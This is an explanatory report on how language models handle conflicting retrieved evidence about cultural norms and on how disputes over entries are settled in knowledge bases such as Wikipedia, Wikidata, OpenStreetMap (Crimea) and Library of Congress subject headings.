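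Telling a model about the conflicts in its first answer helped more than a general request for balance. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% with ordinary retrieval to 89.0% when it could revise its answers after seeing the conflicts. Instructions to pay attention to the evidence, without this feedback, raised it only to 86.8%. On the questions with conflicts, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

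In one failure, a model was asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. It first chose the answer in the key, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After seeing the conflict, it switched, because chewing was also described as illegal on several authoritative-looking pages. Search results can easily include more pages that repeat a popular mistake about another country than pages that get it right.

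### When the sources disagree about a norm

No published test seems to give a model several sources that disagree about a cultural norm and check whether it handles the disagreement properly. The results on territory may not carry over to cultural norms. Li and colleagues pointed out when they introduced BorderLines that people can accept that another culture does things differently, but one country's claim to a territory rules out another's. Many disagreements about customs should therefore be easier to reconcile, provided the model knows which group each source describes.

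*The Culture Within* describes the closest experiment, in which a prompt gave a model one false statement that contradicted what it had already learned. For example, people in Indonesia don't usually open a present as soon as they receive it. The prompt stated that they do, then asked what a host should do with a gift. The researchers kept the wording of each false norm the same and changed only how the prompt presented it. The table shows the percentage of answers that still followed the real norm.

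| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| With no source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| As hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen followed the false norm much less often than the other models when it came without a source, but just as often when it came with one. In a larger set of scenarios where the models failed to follow the real norm, more than 80% of their answers followed the false one without any reservation. These models are fairly small, and larger ones may follow false norms less often.

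If a user's brief expression of doubt can restore so much of what a model knows, a note such as "disputed by" in a knowledge base entry might do the same. But nobody seems to have tested such a note in a retrieved entry, and models may give more weight to what the user says. The notes would also be useless if every entry had one, because the model would have no reason to trust the sound entries.

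*Whose Norms?* (2026) tests a different conflict, between a norm and the preferences of the people involved. In several everyday cases, models applied the norm where human judges would have let people do as they liked. This fits the general pattern of models treating a stated custom as more binding than it is.

The effect of naming a source is the most worrying result for the two wedding entries. If the entry about household goods cites a guidebook and the one about money cites nobody, a model may well follow the first, even if the guidebook is thirty years old and the second entry came from a bride who married last month.

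## What do editors of open knowledge bases fight over, and how do the fights end?

Volunteers write Wikipedia and Wikidata, which supply much of the material that models look up. When editors disagree, they can discuss the matter or undo each other's work, and if they keep undoing it, the result is an edit war. Both sites keep old versions and past discussions, so researchers can study fights that the current page doesn't show.

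### Measuring edit wars on Wikipedia

Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues (2013), in *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia*, ranked the articles in ten language editions by how hard editors had fought over them, using copies from March 2010. Their software counted a revert whenever an edit made an article identical to the version before last. Many reverts are routine, such as those that remove vandalism, so the researchers counted only pairs of editors who had each reverted the other. An article's score is

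$$M = E \sum_{(i,j)} \min(N_i, N_j),$$

where $E$ is the number of people who have edited the article and $N_i$ is the number of edits by editor $i$. The sum covers every pair of editors who reverted each other, except the pair with the highest value. The researchers left that pair out so that a feud between two people wouldn't make a whole article look controversial.

Suppose 20 people have edited an article on tipping, and three pairs of them have reverted each other. The editors in the first pair have made 200 and 50 edits, those in the second 30 and 12, and those in the third 40 and 2. Each pair counts for the smaller of its two edit counts, which gives 50, 12 and 2. Without the first pair, $M$ is 20 × (12 + 2) = 280. The editor with two edits may be a vandal, but the third pair adds only 20 × 2 = 40 to the score.

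Yasseri and colleagues sorted the 100 most contested articles in each language edition by subject. Politics made up 25% of them, places 17% and religion 15%. "Jesus" was in the top ten in English, German, French and Czech. Other fights were more local. Half of the Spanish top ten were football clubs, and the Romanian list included the Disney Channel. Of the 100 most contested English articles, 67 were not on the German, French or Spanish lists. The fact that editors in one language don't fight over an article is therefore weak evidence that speakers of other languages agree with it.

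Few of the top-ten articles in any edition were about customs, with circumcision a clear exception. People may still disagree about customs, but the score multiplies the amount of fighting by the number of editors, so an article that few people edit can hardly rank high.

Some fights die down quickly. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) cites a study of English, Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedia articles about the Russia-Ukraine war. Reverts rose after the full-scale invasion in 2022 but returned to normal within two weeks. The study's researchers suggest that growing consensus and new limits on who could edit explain the drop. On English Wikipedia, only accounts with over 500 edits and at least 30 days on the site can edit articles on the war.

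Kurek and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced editors of the English articles, who reported disruption from both Russia-aligned and Ukraine-aligned accounts. The limits reduced it but didn't end it, partly because some partisans were experienced editors who knew how to twist Wikipedia's policies in their side's favour. Several interviewees felt burnt out or frustrated. A falling revert rate can therefore mean that editors have agreed, that some can no longer edit, or that others have tired of arguing.

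In one fight, editors disagreed over whether the summary box at the top of the article on the invasion should list countries as belligerents if they had sent military equipment. The text of an article can explain what each country sent, but a list of belligerents either includes a country or leaves it out. Knowledge bases consist largely of such yes-or-no choices, and a model that reads only the box gets the editors' choice without the explanation.

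### Two pictures of conflict on Wikidata

Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello (2022), in *Leveraging Wikidata's edit history in knowledge graph refinement tasks*, looked for edit wars in Wikidata. They collected 9.7 million items, with 443 million revisions, from its most important classes, such as people, countries and cities. They counted an edit war whenever someone added a value, someone removed or replaced it, and the original value later came back.

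The property "sex or gender" had by far the most edit wars. "Instance of", which assigns an item to a class, came second, and all the other properties had considerably fewer. Most of the classes with the highest average number of edit wars per item were kinds of territory. So editors fought most often over how to classify people, things and places.

The definition is broad, though. If a vandal changes a singer's gender and another editor restores it, that counts as a war, although nobody seriously disagreed. As worded, it would also count an editor accidentally deleting a value and putting it back. Ranking properties by totals also favours those that appear on many items. The dataset included about 3.9 million people, most of whom have a value for "sex or gender", so this property could come first even if fights were rare on any one person's page.

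*Agreeing and disagreeing in collaborative knowledge graph construction* examined a random sample of 567,220 Wikidata items and found that only 0.05% of their 11.2 million revisions were labelled as reverts. The researchers concluded that edits were a poor guide to disagreement on Wikidata and studied its discussions instead.

The researchers sampled 23 threads from each of the three kinds of discussion with the most posts and participants per thread. One researcher read all 69 and judged 21 controversial.

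| Kind of discussion | Threads sampled | Controversial |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for comment on policies and practices | 23 | 12 |
| Proposals to delete a property | 23 | 7 |
| Proposals to create a property | 23 | 2 |

Of the 21 controversial threads, 20 were about how to organise knowledge, defined broadly to include which sources to accept. Only four were about the accuracy of facts, and three of those were also about organisation. In one thread, 17 editors wrote 73 posts over six months about whether Find a Grave, a user-written website, was a good enough source for dates of death.

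Thirteen of the 21 controversial threads reached no consensus, compared with 18 of the other 48. Many threads sat inactive for months until an administrator closed them. The existing practice then continues, whether or not most people support it. Creating a property often takes only two or three votes, while deleting one tends to involve a much longer argument. A poorly defined category can therefore be easy to add to the ontology and hard to remove.

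### How both pictures can be right

Wikidata's size partly explains this. If 0.05% of the 443 million revisions in the edit-war study were reverts, there would still be about 220,000 of them. The two studies also looked at different items. Most items in a random sample are obscure, and *Agreeing and disagreeing* cites earlier research in which 95% of Wikidata items had only one editor. Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello deliberately chose classes that get more attention.

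The studies also measured different things. If an editor restores an old value by retyping it, the edit isn't labelled as a revert. The edit-war definition includes such edits, but a count of labelled reverts leaves them out.

Edit wars are usually about one value on one item, such as a particular person's gender, while long discussions are more often about a rule for thousands of items, such as whether sex and gender should be one property. Allowing for this difference, the studies largely agree, since both found that classification causes many of the disputes. The discussion study is better evidence that these disputes are sincere, because it found very few vandals. But it sampled the places where arguments seemed most likely, so its 30% rate of controversy doesn't apply to Wikidata as a whole.

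This suggests that many of the hardest fights in a cultural knowledge base will be about which group an entry covers rather than what the group does. Editors might easily agree that people cook borscht in Kyiv and still argue for months about whether to class the dish as Ukrainian, Eastern European or Ashkenazi Jewish.

### Is the losing side's entry false?

A model that uses Wikidata normally gets only the current values. A developer could also use the edit history, for example by treating every removed statement as a mistake. Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello tested something close to this with three programs, none of them language models, that predict an item's class. The programs learn to tell true triples from false ones, which developers usually create by swapping in random values.

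The researchers tried two kinds of false examples: statements that editors had removed, with and without those involved in edit wars, and random values that excluded all removed statements. The table shows the percentage of 4,193 test cases in which each program's first guess was right.

| False examples used in training | RotatE | TransE | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 8.6 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
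| Removed statements | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Removed statements, leaving out edit wars | 14.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random values, but never a removed statement | 16.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 |

For two of the three programs, treating removed statements as false did much worse than using random values. Protecting removed statements gave the best results for RotatE and MuRE, but not for TransE, which did badly throughout. An edit to the entry for the truck maker MAN helps explain this. Editors changed its class from "company" to "business", though "company" was hardly false. A program trained to reject "company" would learn that it was false.

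Leaving out the edit wars helped all three programs. The researchers suggest that values in an edit war are often not clearly wrong and are more likely to return later. An edit history therefore seems more useful for finding disagreements than for finding errors. A developer could use it to add warnings to entries whose values keep changing back and forth, but the study didn't test this.

The history also matters because many systems work from a copy of the database. A copy made during an edit war contains whichever value was saved last, and a model that uses the copy may repeat that value for years after the war has ended.

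### "Sex or gender": a compromise that nobody has replaced

Wikidata's editors created a property with the English name "gender" in February 2013, two days after someone proposed it. Its allowed values were male, female, intersex and unknown. On the day it was created, editors gave it names in Italian, Portuguese and Czech that meant "sex". In December 2013, after a long discussion, they settled the mismatch by renaming it "sex or gender" in every language. Metilli and Paolini trace this history in *Non-binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*.

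By then, bots (programs that edit automatically) were already filling in the values. At least seven added gender data in the first two years. Some copied it from Wikipedia categories such as "Women physicists" or from library databases. Others guessed it from people's first names or from the most common pronoun in their Wikipedia article. By June 2015, coverage had reached 93.8%. Editors have since corrected many errors by hand, but Metilli and Paolini think a significant number probably remain.

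The first big fight over a trans person's entry came in August 2013, when the American whistleblower Chelsea Manning announced that she was a woman. Some editors resisted changing her name and gender, which led to edit wars. Editors later began to label trans people more consistently as "transgender female" or "transgender male".

A less visible change in 2014 affected many more people. Someone altered the classes so that "transgender female" was no longer a kind of "female", and likewise for men. Until editors restored the old classification in 2016, a query for all women left out everyone labelled as a transgender woman, although nobody had changed those women's own entries. A model that relied on such a query would have had no sign that anyone was missing. Similarly, if an editor of a cultural knowledge base moved "Balinese" out of the class "Indonesian", a search for Indonesian customs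 could miss every Balinese entry, even though the entries themselves would still be correct.

In 2019 an editor proposed splitting the property in two, with the existing one becoming "gender" and a new one recording sex. Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys summarise the arguments in *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing*. Supporters said that sex and gender are distinct concepts and need separate fields. Some opponents feared that a field for sex would invite harassment of trans and non-binary people. Others pointed out that some languages don't distinguish between the two.

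The supporters are right that the combined property is ambiguous, because a user can't tell whether "female" refers to someone's body, identity or legal status. But the fear of harassment is a serious objection, and better definitions wouldn't remove it, because a separate field would give anyone who wanted to publish a trans person's birth sex an official place to do so. The objection about languages seems weaker, since editors could explain the difference in a description. Editors faced a similar difficulty with "brother" and "sister", and merged the two properties in 2017 even though several languages have no word for "sibling".

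Another option is not to record the gender of living people. This would protect their privacy but make gaps in coverage harder to measure. According to Odell and colleagues, about 82% of the people with a value for the "sex or gender" property in May 2022 were male. Members of a Wikidata group on LGBT subjects also argue that leaving gender out would hide people who fought to have theirs recognised. Wikidata warns editors that some properties may violate people's privacy, but American Libraries' *Too Much Information?* (2022) reported that "sex or gender" did not carry this warning.

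Wikidata's gender data can be incomplete even when the right categories exist. In April 2022 Metilli and Paolini found 585 people listed as non-binary, or about 8 in every 100,000, compared with an estimated 360 per 100,000 in society. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because editors can rarely establish how historical people saw themselves. Bots that guess gender from first names probably contributed too, since they can't identify non-binary people. Metilli and Paolini also collected about 600 English-language discussions of gender on Wikidata and used software to group their vocabulary into nine topics, none of which had "non-binary" among its ten leading words.

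The 2019 proposal did not produce a consensus. *The P21 Problem*, a 2023 student project by Rodriguez named after the property's number, found no consensus and no established guidelines for using the property. A research task on Wikimedia Phabricator calls the property somewhat ambiguous but leaves a better scheme to the wider community because the job is too large for one research project. A post from Cambridge University's Moore Library explains that no one person made these decisions and that editors can reconsider any of them. In practice, the 2013 compromise stays in force because nobody has gathered enough support for an alternative.

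Odell and colleagues recommend a way to make individual entries more trustworthy in the meantime. For a university researcher, the editor would quote the pronouns on the person's own profile page, link to an archived copy, and note that the gender is inferred. Readers of the full entry could then judge the evidence. But a model that receives only "sex or gender: female" can't tell whether the value came from the person's own words or from a bot that inferred it from the name Alice.

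### How a small group captured Croatian Wikipedia

The fight over "sex or gender" remained open because nobody could impose a solution. On Croatian Wikipedia, by contrast, a small group of administrators controlled the edition from at least 2011 until 2020 (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023, *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*). They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted, blocked or banned editors who objected.

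The clearest example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called it a "concentration and extermination camp". From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave known deniers' much lower victim estimates the same weight as those of professional historians. Readers who saw both sets of sources might easily have thought the article was balanced.

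Serbian Wikipedia faced similar pressures. Serbian and Croatian are very close, both editions started in February 2003, and nationalist stories about the past appealed to readers of both. The Serbian edition had problems too, including an early article that played down the Srebrenica massacre before editors began to fight over it, but no single group took control. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people in 2022, including five Croatian and four Serbian editors.

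| | Croatian edition | Serbian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 213,000 | 662,000 |
| Active editors, monthly average since 2016 | 181 | 318 |
| Devices used to read it, monthly average since 2016 | 4 million | 4 million |
| How editors became administrators | personal ties to the ruling group | at first, by staying active for a month |
| Rules for removing administrators | none on the policy page in June 2021 | written rules, with limits on who could vote |
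| Outreach beyond editing | none, according to a former editor | an active local organisation, Wikimedia Serbia |

The researchers think three conditions together made capture possible. The first was that the edition was worth capturing. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia both had many readers and a national audience. The Bosnian edition was smaller, and the Serbo-Croatian edition attracted people tired of nationalist disputes.

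The second condition was a closed leadership. Most of the Croatian edition's founders drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one of their successors was almost the only active person who could appoint administrators. Another built up a personal following, made decisions in private chats and put allies in important positions. Two of these allies were among the people who check whether someone is secretly using several accounts, so the group also controlled the main tool for exposing its own abuses. By contrast, a founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled giving new editors administrator rights after one month and the power to appoint other administrators after two. The researchers think this gave the edition more people to deal with disinformation and a wider range of views. One editor described the community as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers.

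The third condition was a lack of formal rules. Serbian Wikipedia required voters in administrator elections to have an account at least three months old and to have edited recently. This made it harder to rig votes with fake accounts, which the Croatian group often used. The Croatian edition also had no written policy on when administrators could block people. One interviewee remembered an administrator blocking an editor for pointing out the far-right bias, supposedly under a rule against hate speech.

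This explanation is plausible, but comparing two editions isn't enough to tell how much each condition mattered. Serbian also has more native speakers than Croatian, about 7.3 million compared with 4.9 million, and more editors can mean more resistance. The difference in active editors is partly a result of the capture, because many people left the Croatian edition. The interviewees also already knew the outcome when they described the events. Azerbaijani Wikipedia provides some support for the explanation, since editors there have reported similar private decision-making and abuse of blocks, along with revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide.

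The capture ended after years of public complaints by editors and reports in the regional press. By 2020, mainly through volunteers' efforts, many of the administrators had lost their positions and the worst offenders had been banned. Recovery has been slower. In October 2022 the blocking policy was still only a proposal, and one new administrator was spending so much time dealing with vandalism that they had little left for writing rules.

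### What a model would have read

A captured edition can look peaceful because blocked editors can't revert anything. The mutual reverts that Yasseri and colleagues counted may therefore become rarer just as the bias gets worse. A developer who used edit wars to find unreliable articles could miss those where the fight ended because one side blocked the other.

This matters for cultural knowledge bases because some builders rely on Wikipedia's editors to resolve disputes, as Fung and colleagues did for CultureAtlas. That is usually sensible, but a builder who drew local knowledge from a 2019 copy of Croatian Wikipedia could have collected the ruling group's version of history.

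Comparing language editions would have exposed the problem with Jasenovac, since four large editions contradicted the Croatian one. But a developer shouldn't simply side with the majority, because on a topic like a Dalmatian wedding custom, the Croatian article may well be right and the other four may have copied the same mistake from a guidebook. A disagreement between editions is a good reason to check their sources and find out who was free to edit each article.

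## Who has the authority to settle a disputed entry?

A small group was able to capture Croatian Wikipedia partly because it had no written policy on when administrators could block people. Wikidata has more procedures, but its editors still haven't agreed on what to do about "sex or gender". So a disputed entry needs someone with the power to settle it, and the losing side needs a way to challenge the decision. The organisations behind maps, library vocabularies and scientific databases differ widely, mainly in who may propose a change, who decides, what rule they apply, and whether anyone can appeal.

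### Crimea on OpenStreetMap

Anyone with an account can edit OpenStreetMap. Mappers who can't resolve a dispute themselves can take it to the Data Working Group, a volunteer team within the foundation that supports the map. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Data Working Group* page, the team can block a user for up to ten years, though most blocks are messages that the user has to read before editing again. Members usually settle cases informally and rarely vote. Someone who feels unfairly treated can ask a different member to look at the case, then complain to the foundation's elected board, which can overrule the group.

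The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Information for officials and diplomats of countries and entities with disputed territories* (2013) sets out the rule on borders. OpenStreetMap records one set of national borders, which should be those that contributors consider most widely recognised internationally and closest to "realities on the ground", generally meaning physical control. International recognition and physical control usually support the same border, but they conflict in Crimea. The document also gives dissatisfied governments the option of using the data to make their own map with different borders.

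The working group first ruled on Crimea in June 2014, voting by email because the matter was urgent. In the foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2014-06-05 Special Crimea* (2014), it kept the peninsula inside both countries' boundaries but admitted that this was not a good long-term solution. It was more worried about people changing place names from one language to another. A government declaration was not enough reason to change a name. Mappers could do so only to correct a mistake, or because most of the signs or the residents' own usage had changed.

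In November 2018 the group changed its mind and adopted a new resolution by majority vote at a meeting of nine members, according to the foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018 11 15* (2018). The resolution, in *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018-11-14 Crimea* (2018), put Crimea in Russia's boundary and not Ukraine's for as long as Russia controlled it on the ground. The land boundaries would still be marked as disputed, and the group took no position on whether Russia's control was legal.

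Ukrainian mappers objected immediately. In OpenStreetMap Ukraine's *The Ukrainian community declares disagreement with the DWG decision* (2018), they called the ruling a direct threat to their country's sovereignty. Kilkenni's *DWG authority on decisions over territorial disputes* (2018) argued that the group's job was to deal with vandalism, copyright violations and edit wars, not to rule on territory. Kilkenni added that most people in the Ukrainian forum had asked the group to leave the compromise alone. The 2013 document mentions international recognition before physical control. OpenStreetMap didn't show Transnistria or South Ossetia as part of Russia, although Kilkenni thought Russia controlled both.

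One commenter, imagico, replied that resolving editing conflicts was the group's job and that it had asked for input beforehand. Another, Tomas Straupis, disputed that anyone had really been consulted, since the October notice on the main mailing list mentioned only that the group was discussing Crimea.

On 17 November the board received a request to review the ruling. On 10 December van Exel announced in *Board decision on Crimea complaint* (2018) that the board had reversed the ruling and would explain why in the next few weeks. Members pressed for details at the following meeting. The foundation's *Board/Minutes/2018-12-20* (2018) record that the board had passed no formal resolution and held no extra meeting. Two directors who also belonged to the working group had abstained, and the others had discussed the case among themselves. They were still working out what reasons to give. Van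 Exel, who had been handling the matter, had meanwhile left the board.

Members finally received a response in February, according to the foundation's *OSMF updates/2019-02* (2019). The main reason, according to a message quoted in Samu's *Crimea situation* (2020), was that the 2014 exception had been "obviously much more acceptable to the OSM community as a whole". The board added that it didn't want to weaken the on-the-ground rule.

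Koppenhoefer (2018), in *Board decision on Crimea complaint*, objected that the board was replacing a general rule with its own case-by-case decisions, even though the foundation's mission statement rules out deciding what or how to map. In 2020 Koppenhoefer asked a later board to reconsider, arguing that the rule exists to solve problems like Crimea and that any exception makes the map look less neutral. Samu replied that the rule needed to be applied with empathy, and quoted the project's principle that it values "community cohesion over data perfection".

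The board's decision is easier to defend than its reasoning. The 2013 document mentions international recognition, so keeping Crimea in Ukraine's boundary fits at least half of the rule. But the board relied on what the community would accept. That standard tends to reward whichever side is larger or objects more loudly, and it gives people in the next dispute little idea of what they would have to show. The best part of the procedure was that the two people who had belonged to the working group didn't judge the appeal, and the worst was that the losing side waited about two months for an explanation.

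OpenStreetMap still maps Crimea as part of both Russia and Ukraine, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories*. The same page shows that mappers apply the rule of following actual control unevenly elsewhere. They map the Kuril Islands as Russian and the Paracel Islands as Chinese because those countries control them. But in 2023 they still mapped South Ossetia and Abkhazia as part of Georgia, and the summit of Mont Blanc as part of both France and Italy.

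The foundation now describes the rule more simply. In the foundation's *Board/Minutes/2026-05* (2026), the policy is that borders reflect "areas of control", meaning whose police and army are in charge. The minutes don't mention recognition, so on this wording Crimea is plainly an exception. The board had recently received complaints about the borders of Cyprus, Georgia and Kuwait. The Cypriot ambassador in London sent a heartfelt letter about being in Cyprus when Turkey invaded, but this did not change the policy. The chair, Craig Allan, has drafted a new version of the 2013 document. (That document also came out of a complaint, after a long discussion between a former chair and Cyprus's representative in London.)

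Volunteers who settle disputes can also be threatened with lawsuits. In Whistler, Canada, a cyclist built a trail in the woods and objected when another cyclist recorded it by GPS and added it to the map. According to the foundation's *Board/Minutes/2026-07* (2026), the builder claims copyright in the trail as an artistic work. The builder's lawyer has threatened to sue the foundation, two members of the working group and the original mapper. The foundation was still checking whether it could afford its own lawyers. Any group that takes responsibility for a cultural knowledge base could face the same problem, and a small research team would have even less money to defend itself.

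### How "Illegal aliens" left the library catalogue

Library of Congress Subject Headings are standard terms that libraries use to label works by subject. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) reports that thousands of local libraries rely on the Library's resources, so a change to a heading spreads well beyond the Library's own catalogue.

Libraries in a cooperative programme can propose subject headings, but the Library of Congress decides on them after publishing the proposals in a list and inviting comments by email. Its *Tentative Monthly List 04 LCSH (April 2026)* (2026), for example, invited comments until 29 April on headings not yet approved. The process can be slow. Comments on the *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)* (2025), which included a proposal to rename "African American History Month" as "Black History Month", were due in March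 2026.

The best-known dispute began in 2013, when Melissa Padilla, a Dartmouth College student who had once been undocumented, came across the heading "Illegal aliens" while doing research. The table is based largely on *Providing alternative subject headings for controversial Library of Congress subject headings* (2019), a discussion paper by the Alliance Cataloging Standing Group, a group of cataloguers in the north-western United States.

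| Date | Who acted | Preferred heading |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Dartmouth students, with librarians' help | Undocumented immigrants |
| February 2015 | Library of Congress | Illegal aliens (no change) |
| March 2016 | Library of Congress | Noncitizens, with Unauthorized immigration |
| June 2016 | House of Representatives | Illegal aliens |
| By 2019 | At least 30 libraries and library groups | Undocumented immigrants, added or substituted locally |
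| November 2021 | Library of Congress | Noncitizens, with Illegal immigration |

After the Library of Congress refused the students' request, the American Library Association passed a resolution asking it to reconsider. In March 2016 the Library concluded that people often misunderstood "aliens" and that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative. Roll Call reported that about 6,900 catalogue records needed revising.

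The Library had proposed the change as one of nearly 100 routine updates, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. Within weeks, Representative Diane Black introduced the "Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act" to block it. infoDOCKET (2016), a library news site, reported that other lawmakers wrote to the acting head of the Library and that the Library opened a public survey on the proposals. In June the House added a provision to the Library's funding bill that required the Library to keep the old terms.

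The Library's cataloguing division had the formal authority to choose a heading, but it depended on Congress for money. According to American Libraries, the Library consulted its congressional committees, and in June 2019 it told the American Library Association to expect no progress for the foreseeable future. Violet Fox, who led a working group on alternatives, took this to mean nothing would happen until the politics changed.

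Some libraries changed their own catalogues without waiting for the Library to act. The University of Colorado Boulder kept the official heading but added "Undocumented immigrants" beside it, and ran a script every month to find new records that needed the addition. Bard College replaced the official heading. The north-western cataloguers were torn about doing the same. One worried about where local changes would stop, since the official headings contain many other biases. A colleague had already asked for "Myanmar" on a book whose official heading was "Burma". Libraries would also have to undo their changes if the national heading improved. But the same cataloguer thought that enough local changes might push the Library to change the heading.

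On 12 November 2021 the Library announced its current replacement for the heading "Illegal aliens", as reported in the American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021). The replacement combines "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", and the Library also updated the other headings that contained "aliens", according to GPO's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*.

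The students therefore got rid of a term they found dehumanising, but its replacement was not the one they had asked for. The word "illegal" also remained, although it now describes the immigration rather than the person. By then, campaigners had spent seven years on petitions, committees and press coverage. People with fewer allies in libraries would probably have given up after the refusal in 2015.

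Political pressure can also change a heading without any argument about its merits. Currier explains that the Library's headings for places generally follow the US Board on Geographic Names, a government body. In February 2025, after an executive order by President Trump, the Library listed 45 proposed revisions, which would rename the Gulf of Mexico "America, Gulf of" and change Mount Denali back to Mount McKinley. Following another authority spares cataloguers from judging each name, but it also lets whoever controls that authority rename a place in library catalogues around the world.

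### Vocabularies that the people described control

The Homosaurus is a vocabulary of LGBTQ terms whose editorial board comes from the community it describes. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* cites it as a queer-led attempt at more accurate subject headings. Libraries can use it alongside their usual headings, and Wikidata has a property that links items to its terms. It can include terms for people whom general vocabularies tend to overlook, such as bisexual Buddhists.

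Users can suggest terms, but the editorial board decides. This has an advantage over the Library's process because nobody has to persuade outsiders that a word is insulting. But a community can disagree about its own vocabulary. Some older people still hear "queer" as an insult, while many younger ones use it for themselves, and a board has to choose a heading for both groups. Some scholars argue that fitting queer lives into any controlled vocabulary is counterproductive.

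Wikidata gives the people it describes a different kind of authority over its "sexual orientation" property. Editors may fill it in only if the person has stated their orientation unambiguously, or if historians widely agree on it after the person's death. This protects people from being outed, but it leaves large gaps. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* checked the Wikidata entries of people profiled by an archive of LGBTQ religious movements. Only 18.4% of the entries for people not listed by the archive as allies recorded a queer identity, through either this property or "sex or gender". Heterosexual people's orientation is usually missing too, since they rarely announce it.

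Indigenous peoples have developed the most detailed alternative. Researchers often follow the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These principles make data easier to share but don't address who had the right to share it in the first place. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles to fill this gap:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from the use of their data.
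- **Authority to control:** They should be able to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
- **Responsibility:** Those who use the data should show how they support Indigenous peoples' self-determination.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage.

Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, offers labels that put some of this into practice. A community chooses a label for traditional knowledge and can adapt its text. It can use a label to ask people to credit the community, avoid commercial use or listen to a recording only in a certain season. Other labels mark material as sacred or restricted to women. The Library of Congress displays labels from the Passamaquoddy people of Maine beside 1890 recordings of their songs and stories.

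The authority to settle a disputed entry covers more than whether the entry is correct. Even if an entry describes a funeral custom perfectly, the people who practise the custom might not want a chatbot to explain it to strangers. The Wikidata ranks and qualifiers described earlier don't record that objection, because they concern whether a statement is true, current or disputed.

The labels generally express a community's wishes and don't bind users as a legal licence does. Software can also drop them as easily as it drops qualifiers. A website could hide a seasonal story for half the year, but a model trained on the text would retain it all year. A developer who wants to respect such a label would have to keep the material out of training and control when the software can look it up.

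### Scientific ontologies and permanent identifiers

The OBO Foundry is a collaboration between developers of ontologies for biology and medicine. It expects each ontology to have a named contact person and a public place to report problems, usually an issue tracker. A scientist who thinks a definition is wrong can open an issue there. The ontology's editors discuss it and publish any change they accept in a new versioned release. A scientist who still disagrees can reopen the discussion or, as a last resort, build a rival ontology.

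The most useful part of this procedure is how editors withdraw a term. They mark it as obsolete and, where they can, point to a replacement. They keep its identifier and don't reuse it for something else. Databases that used the old term can then detect the change and update their records.

A cultural knowledge base could easily copy this. Suppose its editors withdrew JP-3, the entry that calls a tip in Japan possibly rude. If they deleted the row, a developer who had trained a model on it might never know. If they instead marked it obsolete in a numbered release, the developer could search the training data for "JP-3" and find every example based on it. This wouldn't remove the claim from the trained model, but the developer would know which models to check.

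The rule for deciding disputes is harder to borrow. Editors of a cell ontology can refer to experiments, and their expertise gives them a reasonable claim to make the final decision. Anthropologists and computer scientists have a much weaker claim to decide what is polite at a wedding in another culture.

### When a company has the last word

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, generates the articles, many of which started as adaptations of Wikipedia's. Readers can't edit them directly. At first they could only report errors through a form, but by the end of 2025 they could also suggest specific edits, which Grok accepted or rejected.

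This can be much faster than the Library of Congress, and readers can suggest a change without allies in a professional association. But the same model writes the article and judges the complaint, so it may reject a correction because of the same error the reader is trying to fix. On OpenStreetMap, by contrast, the directors who belonged to the working group recused themselves when the board reviewed the group's ruling. A company can also change how its model handles a whole subject by changing the model's instructions, without persuading any editors.

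The table compares the five vocabularies and databases in which someone rules on the content of entries. Local Contexts isn't included because its labels govern how people use material.

| | Who may propose | Who decides | By what rule | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | Any mapper, by editing | The working group, if mappers can't agree | Mainly physical control, with exceptions | Ask another member, then the board |
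| Library of Congress headings | Member libraries and the Library's staff | The Library | Current usage, or the US names board for places | Propose again, or lobby |
| Homosaurus | Users can suggest terms | The editorial board | Accuracy and usefulness to queer people | Suggest again |
| OBO Foundry ontologies | Anyone, through an issue tracker | Each ontology's editors | Scientific evidence and shared design principles | Reopen the issue or build a rival |
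| Grokipedia (end of 2025) | Readers can suggest edits | Grok, under xAI's control | Whatever xAI instructs Grok to apply | Suggest again |

Only OpenStreetMap has a formal appeal to people who didn't make the original decision. With the others, the losing side can ask the same people again, put pressure on them from outside, or go elsewhere. Outside pressure worked for the Dartmouth students, and also for the members of Congress who opposed them.

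### Who answers for the AI collections?

Collections built for language models have even less visible governance. The project page for CultureBank, by Shi and colleagues, describes how many entries come from TikTok and Reddit and what the team used them for. Its text gives no version number, names no maintainer and doesn't explain how a member of a described group could object to an entry. (The code and data have separate pages, where someone might be able to contact the team or report a problem.)

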